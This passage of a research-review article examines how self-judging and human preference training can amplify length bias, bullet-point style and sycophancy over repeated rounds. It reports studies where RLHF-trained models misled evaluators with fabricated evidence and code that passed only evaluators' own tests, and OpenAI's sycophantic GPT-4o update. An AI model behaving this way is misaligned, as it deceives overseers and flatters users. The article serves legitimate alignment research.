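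In their last experiment, Tu and colleagues dropped the reward model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for six rounds on pairs in which only one solution reached the right answer. Its average score on five benchmarks rose from 32.0 to 48.2, similar to the scores of models trained from the same starting point with reinforcement learning. Progress had almost stopped after three rounds, so they made the sampling more random in later rounds to get more varied solutions, which produced further gains.

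The solutions grew from an average of 667 tokens before training to 881 after it, even though no judge could favour length. The average barely changed on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, going from 651 to 654 tokens, but it rose from 748 to 1,251 on AIME24, a harder competition. Most of the growth was therefore on difficult problems, where extra working can help, although some of it could still be unnecessary, which a rule that checks only the final answer can't detect.

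## What happens when the model judges its own samples?

A rule that checks final answers stays the same when the policy changes. Most writing and advice can't be checked by such a rule, and paying human raters every round is expensive, so several groups in 2024 had the policy label its own samples. The judge then gets better or worse along with the policy, but after the initial data there are no outside labels to correct its mistakes.

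### Two ways for a policy to judge itself

The first way to have a model judge its own samples is to ask it for a grade. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) prompted their policy with a question, an answer and a five-point scale, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The policy wrote a short justification and then a score. The fourth point requires an answer to be comprehensive and well organised, so the instructions themselves reward some length and layout.

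The second way is to use the implicit reward. After a round of DPO, the log-ratio $\beta\log(\pi_t/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ gives every answer a score without a grading prompt. This suits small models, which are poor at grading. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) prompted models with about 7 billion parameters to grade their own answers, and performance fell in the first self-judged round.

### How an error returns in the next judge

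Suppose 20 per cent of the original policy's answers about the bicycle chain are bulleted lists, and lists are no better than plain answers. In the first round, training on the preferences of human raters who like bullets raises the log-odds of a list by 0.5. Later rounds use the policy's own implicit reward to judge its samples. After the first round, this reward scores a list $0.5\beta$ above an equally good plain answer.

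If the next round fits that score exactly, and training uses the latest policy as its reference, the exact solution gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\log\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\Big)=\pi_t(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Let $s_t$ be the total change, after $t$ rounds, in the log-odds that a response contains a list. If the judge compares the latest policy with the starting policy, each round doubles this change, so $s_{t+1}=2s_t$. If it compares the latest policy with the previous one, each round repeats the last round's change, so $s_{t+1}=s_t+(s_t-s_{t-1})$. The table uses illustrative numbers to show the share of responses with lists in each case.

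| Rounds completed | Judge compares with the original policy | Judge compares with the previous policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (human labels) | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 53% |
| 4 | 93% | 65% |

The raters expressed their preference for bullets only once, and self-judging then amplified it. Whatever the policy learned about content grows in the same way, so bullets gain no influence relative to content, but they still become more common in the answers.

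In practice, training procedures usually keep only the label and discard the strength of the preference. If a policy gives the longer of two equally good answers a 56 per cent chance of winning, it will label the longer one the winner every time it acts as the judge. DPO then increases the margin between the two answers as if the preference were certain. Wang, He and colleagues call this overconfident labelling and consider it the main source of accumulated bias.

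The feedback loop is less direct when the model is prompted to act as the judge. The model uses the same weights to write and to grade, but training it to write bullet points doesn't necessarily change how it grades them. Only experiments can show how strongly the two are linked.

### Self-Rewarding: better grades and longer answers

In 2024, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. They then ran two rounds in which the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times. In each round, DPO trained the model to prefer the answer with the highest average grade over the one with the lowest. The second round started from the model produced by the first.

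| Policy | Raw win rate on AlpacaEval | Average length (characters) | Judge agrees with human ranking of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-judging | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| After round 1 | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| After round 2 | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The judge improved without new grading examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions better also follows grading instructions better. The test used about 540 answers written by people, so gains of one or two points may be partly chance, and the result is weak evidence of how the judge treats padding in the policy's own answers.

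Answers lengthened by 42 per cent in the first round and 64 per cent in the second. The win rate doubled, but it wasn't corrected for length, so the increase could reflect longer answers rather than better ones. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves preferred later versions over the baseline by growing margins, so some of the gain was probably real. Accuracy on GSM8K school mathematics fell from 60.3 to 57.7 per cent. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly on mathematics, and has the model judge each step of a solution instead.

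### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) addresses the concern that a policy will become too good for an untrained judge to grade well. Besides answering and judging, the model acts as a meta-judge, which compares two gradings of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. DPO then trains the model on pairs of answers and pairs of gradings. The experiment ran four rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with judge training only in the first two.

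The method also limits length when it chooses pairs. Suppose the grades for one prompt run from 3 to 5 and $\rho=0.4$. The method treats all answers in the top 40 per cent of that range (4.2 or above) as equally good and picks the shortest as the winner. The loser is the longest answer in the bottom 40 per cent (3.8 or below). The baseline in the table is ordinary self-rewarding with the same kind of length control.

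| Rounds completed | Baseline: length-controlled win rate | Baseline: characters | Meta-Rewarding: length-controlled win rate | Meta-Rewarding: characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.5% | 1,943 | 25.5% | 1,943 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 1,983 | 27.9% | 1,949 |
| 2 | 30.4% | 1,940 | 32.7% | 2,001 |
| 3 | 34.9% | 1,967 | 35.5% | 2,064 |
| 4 | 35.5% | 2,005 | 39.4% | 2,003 |

Length stayed almost constant for four rounds, so self-judging doesn't have to produce longer and longer answers. But the tendency toward longer answers remained. Switching the length control off for the fourth round alone raised the average to 2,063 characters for the baseline and 2,212 for Meta-Rewarding. At $\rho=0.3$, the average fell to 1,806 characters for the baseline but still rose to 2,127 for Meta-Rewarding. Training the judge may have strengthened its preference for longer answers, although the two policies also differed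 in other ways by then.

Other biases clearly grew. When two gradings gave different scores, the meta-judge picked the one with the higher score 63 per cent of the time in the first round and 98 per cent in the second. Its preference for whichever grading came first rose from 44 to 68 per cent. The judge learned from these choices, and its average grade for answers by the original Llama model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The answers came from the same model each time, so the average rose because the judge graded more generously. When most grades are close to the maximum, good answers are harder to tell apart.

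The judge's agreement with GPT-4 on 170 pairs of answers improved only modestly, from 51.5 per cent before the first round to 57.4 per cent after the fourth. Guessing would give 50 per cent. In a second test, each judge chose the best and worst of seven answers. By the fourth round, GPT-4 agreed with the trained judge's order 64.5 per cent of the time and with the baseline's 64.4 per cent, so this test doesn't explain Meta-Rewarding's higher win rate.

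### Implicit rewards and length: SPA and DICE

*Spread Preference Annotation* (SPA; Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a model can improve from a few outside labels. SPA first trains a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs. In later rounds, the policy writes two answers to each new prompt and labels them by its implicit reward relative to the model before DPO. SPA also softens the least confident labels. In a separate run, the researchers subtracted a length penalty from the reward before choosing each winner.

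| Stage | Characters, no penalty | Characters, penalty | Length-controlled win rate, no penalty | Length-controlled win rate, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 901 | – | 7.6% | – |
| DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs | 1,802 | – | 9.0% | – |
| Self-judged round 1 | 2,150 | 2,013 | 11.9% | 11.4% |
| Self-judged round 2 | 2,749 | 2,448 | 16.2% | 14.5% |

Training on the labelled data doubled the length of answers, and self-judging made them longer still. The penalty prevented about a third of the later growth and lowered the win rate by 1.8 points. Answers grew even though the researchers capped the training samples at 300 tokens, or roughly 900 characters by their estimate, possibly because a capped answer often has no ending, so training on it doesn't teach the policy when to stop.

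A third round raised the raw win rate from 19.9 to 21.1 per cent, but the length-controlled rate fell from 16.2 to 15.4 per cent. Different samples of the 2,000 labels had produced length-controlled rates between 13.8 and 16.4 per cent after two rounds, so the drop may be chance, but it still suggests that progress had stalled.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, measured the judge's taste for length directly. Their method, DICE, starts from a policy that has already had a round of DPO. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the implicit reward, taken relative to the previous policy, picks the best and the worst. In the first round, winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than losers. DICE therefore subtracts a length term:

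$$r_{\mathrm{LR}}(x,y;\alpha)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\alpha|y|$$

DICE searches for the $\alpha$ that brings the average length difference between winners and losers closest to zero. It settled on 0.023, which brought the difference to −21 characters. DICE also replays preference data from the original DPO training, which makes up half of each round's pairs, to keep the policy from drifting on its own labels. The table shows the two measures separately after one round on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model.

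| Replayed pairs | $\alpha$ | Characters | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,570 | 13.3% |
| None | 0.023 | 2,109 | 18.9% |
| None | 0.046 | 876 | 14.4% |
| Half | 0 | 2,600 | 15.9% |
| Half | 0.023 | 1,848 | 19.0% |
| Half | 0.046 | 1,185 | 14.9% |

Replay alone didn't shorten answers, although it improved the win rate. Old labels keep some outside information in the training data, but half the pairs still came from a judge that strongly favoured length. The penalty caused most of the reduction in length, and doubling it made answers too short. There was some support for targeting equal average length here, since winners and losers in the original preference data were nearly equal in length, but the earlier two-feature calculation showed that this isn't always the right target.

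With both measures, Zephyr's length-controlled win rate rose from 12.7 per cent to 19.0 per cent after one round and 20.7 per cent after two. Prompting the same model to grade its own answers gave 15.4 per cent after one round and 14.1 per cent after two. Chen, Liu and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds of DICE.

They also compared judges on 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8 per cent of pairs, compared with 62.4 per cent for a reward model trained on the same preference data and 65.6 per cent for one trained on 555,000 comparisons. A policy's implicit reward can therefore be a relatively good judge of the policy's samples. But GPT-4o may share the implicit reward's bias toward long answers, which would raise their agreement without making either more accurate.

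The 2025 experiments on preserving preference features found the same tendency: uncorrected self-judging led to much longer answers than judging by PairRM.

### Which earlier policy should the judge compare with?

Kim, Lee and colleagues found that a judge that compares with the original policy gave the best results in their test, although the derivation above suggests that such a judge will compound its errors faster. They took the policy after one self-judged round, when its length-controlled win rate was 10.6 per cent, and ran the second round with four different judges.

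| Judge in the second round | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward relative to the original model | 15.1% | 19.6% |
| Implicit reward relative to the previous policy | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| PairRM | 13.6% | 13.7% |
| The policy's own likelihood, with no reference | 12.8% | 12.4% |

Comparing the current policy with the original model captures everything the policy has learned, including from the labelled pairs, while comparing it with the previous policy captures only the latest round's changes. Useful and spurious preferences both accumulate. The useful ones evidently mattered more over a single round, but the test doesn't show what would happen over several rounds.

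### Checking the judge against the previous round's judge

CREAM uses disagreement between rounds as a warning that labels are unreliable. The latest policy and the one before it each rank the same five answers by implicit reward. A rank correlation $\tau$, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, measures how well the rankings agree. The method converts it to a consistency rate $C=(\tau+1)/2$, averages this over all prompts, and trains on

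$$\mathcal{L}=C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)+(1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)$$

The second term uses the reversed label. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(m)=C$. The target margin is therefore about 1 if the two judges agree on 73 per cent of comparisons, and zero if they agree on half, as it would be for a tie with a random label.

Wang, He and colleagues tested this in 2024 on five benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. The table gives average accuracy.

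| Model and method | Before self-judging | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, plain self-rewarding | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| Llama-2, CREAM | 49.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3, plain self-rewarding | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3, CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% |

Plain self-rewarding made the weaker model much worse in the second round, and CREAM prevented this. Llama-2 reached 59.4 per cent with an external reward model that had access to the benchmarks' labels, so much of the possible improvement still depended on outside information.

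On Llama-3, the rankings of successive judges under plain self-rewarding had correlations of −0.22 and then −0.08, so the judges disagreed more often than they agreed. With CREAM, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.84. These results are strong evidence that plain self-rewarding produces unstable labels, but a stable judge can still be wrong. If both judges prefer bullets, their agreement raises $C$. CREAM also applies one average rate to every pair, so it weakens preferences for content and style alike. It therefore protects against random errors much better than against a shared spurious preference.

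### A guarantee about the model's confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated self-judging can succeed where one round fails. Their meaning of success is narrow. The reward is the policy's own log-probability, $r_t(y\mid x)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$, and the latest policy is the reference. Putting this into the exact solution gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

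so each round makes probable answers more probable. Suppose that a policy can give only two answers, a bulleted list with probability 55 per cent and a plain answer with 45. With $\beta=1$, the list's share rises to 60, 69, 83 and 96 per cent over four rounds, whichever answer is better.

The theory measures the starting point by the policy condition number,

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

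where $y_t^*(x)$ is the policy's most probable answer. If that answer has a probability of 1 per cent on every prompt, $\kappa_t$ is 100. Long answers make it enormous: with 100 tokens and a probability of 0.9 for each, it is about 38,000.

A single round fails on a prompt if the new policy gives its own favourite answer a probability of one half or less. Fu and colleagues prove that, for some hard problem, any method using $n$ samples fails with a probability of at least roughly

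$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could choose from. When $\kappa_0\log|\Pi|$ is about as large as $n$, one round can't reliably make the policy confident.

For $T$ rounds, they prove an upper bound. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the chance that the final policy gives its favourite answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most about

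$$\frac{S+I_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad S=c^{-1/2}, \qquad I_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that the policy assigns to its most likely answer on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. The term $S$ does not depend on the number of rounds, while $I_T$, which reflects the influence of the starting policy, shrinks exponentially with each round. With $n=10{,}000$ and $c=0.01$, $I_T$ falls by a factor of about 3.3 per round.

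The proof assumes that training can reach the best policy, that $\beta$ is no larger than about $1/\sqrt n$, and that $c$ and $\gamma$ are positive. The last assumption fits ordinary prose poorly, because two wordings of the same advice can be almost equally probable. The definition of $c$ also weakens the result. It covers every round, including the start, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$. This means that $I_T$ is never larger than $S$, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound.

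More importantly for spurious features, the theorem doesn't involve true quality. It concerns the probability a policy assigns to its own most probable answer, so a policy that always writes the same padded list satisfies it perfectly. Exact updates raise probabilities to a power, which preserves their order, so the policy only becomes more confident in the answer it originally ranked highest. Fu and colleagues describe the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

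Sharpening can still improve quality when the most likely answer is better than a typical sample. If a policy gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and each of six wrong ones 10 per cent, one round with $\beta=1$ raises the right answer to 73 per cent. This may explain Fu and colleagues' observation that log-probability rewards have worked well on reasoning tasks. Sharpening also affects style, so if the most likely answer has bullets, bullets become more common. When Kim, Lee and colleagues compared four judges for chat, the policy's own likelihood was the least effective.

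### Does a model favour its own style more each round?

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own answers, or answers written in its style, above equally good ones from elsewhere. For an implicit reward relative to the original policy, some of it follows from the definition. Its average score for the current policy's answers, minus its average for the original policy's answers, is

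$$\beta\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_0]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_t]\Big)$$

which is positive whenever the two policies differ and grows as they move apart. In the bicycle example, where lists are no better than plain answers, the gap is about $0.05\beta$ when lists make up 29 per cent of answers and $0.90\beta$ when they make up 65 per cent. If the policy really has improved, part of the gap is deserved, and the reward alone can't show how much.

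A prompted judge has no such identity, so the question has to be answered by measurement. In 2026, Fein and colleagues found that reward models are sensitive to particular language models' writing, but their tests compared finished reward models, not successive rounds of one policy. The self-judging experiments tracked answer length, benchmark scores and agreement with other judges, none of which isolates a preference for the policy's own phrasing. Researchers could measure that preference by writing the same content in the policy's style and in another model's, then giving the same pairs to the judge from every round. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* used a similar design to reveal inflation in its judges' grades, having successive judges grade answers from one unchanging model.

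## What happens when the human raters make the same mistake every round?

Human raters can supply the outside labels that a policy lacks when it judges its own outputs. In simulations with a consistent rater, these labels removed many of a reward model's errors, but real raters make mistakes. More labels help if those mistakes are random, but not if most raters make the same mistake.

### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

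Suppose two groups of raters compare pairs of answers about the bicycle chain that give equally good advice but differ in length. One group chooses at random, while the other slightly prefers longer answers and picks them 56 per cent of the time. The developer pools each group's labels from every round and estimates how often the longer answer wins. The table shows the range in which that estimate falls 95 per cent of the time at these illustrative rates.

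| Labels on such pairs so far | Raters who choose at random | Raters who favour length |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40–60% | 46–66% |
| 1,000 | 47–53% | 53–59% |
| 10,000 | 49–51% | 55–57% |

With 100 labels, the developer can hardly tell the groups apart. With 10,000, a reward model trained on the first group's labels learns that length doesn't matter, while one trained on the second group's labels learns, very precisely, that the longer answer deserves an extra 0.24 points. New labels only bring a reward model closer to what its raters reward, including any mistake they share.

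Random mistakes still weaken the training signal. Suppose raters would pick the better of two answers 80 per cent of the time but press the wrong button on a random fifth of pairs. They then pick the better answer 68 per cent of the time, and the estimated difference in reward shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. The better answer still scores higher, so the policy learns the right preference, but less strongly.

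Asking several people to label each pair and taking the majority label reduces random mistakes but magnifies a shared one. If each rater independently has a 56 per cent chance of picking the longer answer, the majority among five raters picks it 61 per cent of the time, and the majority among 101 picks it 89 per cent.

### Do raters reward agreement?

Sycophancy is a useful test because agreement, like length, is only sometimes part of a good answer. Agreeing with the user belongs in a good answer only when the user is right, and is otherwise spurious.

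In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used a regression to predict which answers people preferred in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworker comparisons. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors that raters would prefer it. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. A language model graded how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. Ties were the most common result in all three data sets.

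| Data set | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and much of it is justified. The Arena votes are the worrying exception, because voters favoured agreement most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Community Alignment, a study of diverse values with annotators in five countries, shows almost no preference for agreement.

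Even perfectly accurate raters can produce labels that favour agreement with the user. Suppose users are right in 80 per cent of prompts, and every pair contains one answer that agrees with the user and one that disagrees. Raters who always choose the accurate answer will choose the agreeing one 80 per cent of the time. A reward model that can't check the facts may learn to reward agreement itself. Adding more prompts in which the user is mistaken would solve this.

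The evidence on confidence and length is less direct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites two 2023 studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or verbose.

### From the raters' preference to the policy's

Shapira and colleagues, whose condition for a feature to spread appeared earlier, also traced the bias back to the labels. They assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern, so a shortage of data can't explain what remains. For a prompt $x$ in which the user is mistaken, let $y_1$ be an answer that agrees and $y_0$ one that corrects the mistake, both drawn from the starting policy. Their measure of bias is

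$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\text{ beats }y_0\mid x)}{P(y_0\text{ beats }y_1\mid x)}\right]$$

If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the learned reward gives agreeing answers a higher average score exactly when $B(x)$ is positive. When it is positive, a small amount of training makes the policy more sycophantic on the prompt $x$.

$B(x)$ can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose agreeing answers win 60 per cent of comparisons against nine in ten corrections, but only 2 per cent against the remaining tenth, which are unusually clear. Raters then choose agreement 54 per cent of the time overall, but $B(x)$ is $0.9\times0.41-0.1\times3.89$, or about −0.02, because the strong preference for the few clear corrections outweighs the weaker preference for agreement over the rest.

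Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. When the researchers sampled more answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, which were the majority.

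If the next round's raters share the bias, the same push starts from a more sycophantic policy.

Sycophancy can also come from pretraining, however. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from pretraining to release, on multiple-choice questions. Models that had only been through pretraining already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further when a professor suggested it than when an unreliable stranger did. But they mostly kept their answers when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every later version that could be compared with its pretrained model gave up correct answers more often.

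This second habit had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning. DPO then reduced it in the Tülu-3 models, but it grew at every stage in OLMo-2. Preference training can therefore weaken or strengthen sycophancy, depending on the rest of the procedure. The models went through each stage once, so these results don't show what repeated rounds would do.

These results show how a developer could misread progress between rounds. Later training stages made the models' lead for their preferred answer two to 20 times as large. If a user's suggestion shifts the log-odds by 2, it overturns an answer that leads by 1 but not one that leads by 5. So if fewer answers change after another round, the model may have become more confident while still giving the user's claim as much weight as before.

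### When raters accept wrong answers more often

So far the raters' bias has stayed constant, but training could also make their mistakes more frequent. In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested this with human evaluators. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs. The reading task had 35 evaluators, all experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge an answer. The programming task had ten, all students with Python experience, who had ten minutes to judge a program.

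After one round of reinforcement learning, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs, although accuracy barely improved. The last two columns of the table cover questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate: before | After | Wrong outputs accepted: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
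| Reading, reward model trained on Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the reading models' outputs contained more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more convincing fabricated evidence. The programming model wrote tangled code that failed the full set of tests but passed the few that evaluators wrote themselves. If these evaluators had labelled the next round, they would have marked about 50 to 70 per cent of such wrong outputs as correct.

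Later criticism weakens this as evidence about ordinary preference training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading model saw only the start of each story, and that 86 to 88 per cent of these excerpts contained too little information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the story. The policy therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible.

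They re-ran the reading task with the Arena-based reward, gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. When they shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately, to imitate real evaluation.

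Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three settings and not the human study. The original evaluators did accept more wrong outputs, so the 2024 results still show what can happen when a judge can't check an answer. But they are poor evidence of how often this happens when the judge can check.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users can also act as raters, as they did in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released to ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

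The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believed the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI published no experiment separating the changes, so the case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

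OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. A trial based on users' approval was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, because users who enjoy agreement will approve of a model that agrees too much.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback and was revising its use of feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction counted heavily.

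Some sycophancy can arise without any new training. OpenAI saw users' stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models with invented user profiles. Placing a matching profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points.

### Can better labelling remove the mistake?

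The evaluators in the 2024 study had relevant experience but still accepted many wrong outputs, so expertise may not help much without time and information. The reference answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. The re-run with full stories also suggests access to the material matters, though it used a reward model instead of human raters and also gave the policy the full stories.

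An AI assistant could save raters time by criticising an answer, writing tests for a program or arguing the other side. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of these methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. An assistant trained on the same raters' preferences could also miss the mistakes they miss, and its help would then make them more confident but no more accurate.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favor agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts, because they may share the mistake in the prompt. Three data sets fit this conjecture. Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were asked to choose as if they had written the request. Both data sets show a stronger preference for agreement than Community Alignment does. But the three also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions, so testing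 the conjecture would require an experiment that varied only the raters.

Written instructions can tell raters to reward accuracy over agreement, but badly chosen criteria can do the opposite. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values as likely to reward sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had a language model write grading criteria for them. The criteria for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter model with criteria that emphasised it and another with criteria that favoured its opposite.

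After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately on 39.9 per cent of test prompts and the second on 36.9 per cent, compared with 37.9 per cent for a model trained with neutral criteria. The gap between the groups grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at the end. Both effects are modest, and 20 values chosen at random gave gaps in both directions. The judge was a language model, so human raters might respond differently to the same criteria.

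To hide style from raters, a developer could show them both answers rewritten in the same layout and at a similar length, then train on the original answers using the raters' labels. If the rewriting preserved the content, raters would judge content alone, and DPO would give length no weight, as in the earlier two-feature calculation. Training on the rewritten answers would lose this benefit because their styles match. Either way, a preference for bullets from earlier rounds could remain.

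Agreement is harder to hide because it is part of what the answer says, but a developer can change how much each prompt counts. In the example where users are right 80 per cent of the time, giving four times the weight to prompts where the user is wrong would make agreeing answers lose as often as they win. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend this kind of rebalancing, though they didn't train a model on rebalanced labels.

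If the labels remain biased, a developer can correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreeing answers that stops a round from increasing agreement with mistaken users. If $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ among agreeing and correcting answers, the penalty is $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$ whenever that is positive. For example, it is about $0.41\beta$ when $m_1$ is 1.5 times $m_0$. They prove that the penalty works under exact optimisation but haven't tested it in training, where it would require reliably detecting both agreement and users' mistakes. The penalty also keeps sycophancy at the starting policy's level instead of removing it, and the models that Yao and colleagues tested already deferred to users' suggestions before any preference training.

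## Can a habit spread across rounds and model generations through reused outputs?

A new model can pick up a habit before its preference training begins. Developers often put an older model's answers into the supervised data for its successor, which learns the older model's style along with the content. The habit can therefore persist after the reward that first encouraged it is gone. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that this kind of copying usually preserves or weakens a habit. But OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that grew over several releases of its models.

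### How copying carries a habit forward

If every supervised fine-tuning example comes from the old model, a new model that copies the old one perfectly will show each habit just as often.

Developers usually mix in other data, however, and choose which outputs to reuse. Suppose a phrase appears in a small share $p_t$ of the old model's answers and nowhere in the other data, and selection makes answers with the phrase $k$ times as likely to be reused. With a fraction $\eta$ of reused answers, the earlier formula for mixing in fresh data reduces to roughly

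$$p_{t+1}\approx\eta\,k\,p_t$$

The phrase spreads when $\eta k$ is greater than 1. Suppose 1 per cent of answers contain it and half the examples are reused. If selection doesn't depend on the phrase ($k=1$), its share halves with every generation, so it persists for a while after the reward is gone. If selection triples the phrase's chances of being kept, its share rises to about 1.5 per cent in the next model and just over 2 per cent in the one after.

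### Seven planted traits

Roe and colleagues planted a trait in an open model, then trained a series of models, each on its predecessor's outputs. They used seven traits: superstitious optimism ("lucky"), a mystical, effusive tone ("bliss"), sycophancy, hopelessness, cynicism about people ("misanthropy"), pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, and harmful advice ("misalignment"). These traits are cruder than a habit of using bullet points but easy to track from one round to the next.

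GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 prompts per trait on a scale from 1 to 100. If $s(M_j)$ is the trait score after round $j$, a run counts as amplification when

$$\max_{j\ge4}\big[s(M_j)-s(M_{\text{seed}})\big]\ge15$$

where $M_{\text{seed}}$ is the model with the newly planted trait. Roe and colleagues chose 15 points to stay above the judge's noise. The rule uses the highest late score, so a brief spike is enough. On the other hand, a model that starts above 85 can't qualify however extreme it becomes.

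| Training | What the next model learns from | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The last model's answers to requests for advice | Original model (reset) | Traits mostly held steady or faded |
| Document training | Documents that the last model wrote from neutral opening lines | Original model (reset) | Amplification in 12 of 270 runs |
| DPO | The last model's answers as winners, the original model's as losers | Last model (continued) | Reliable amplification |
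| DPO | The same pairs | Original model (reset) | Almost no amplification |

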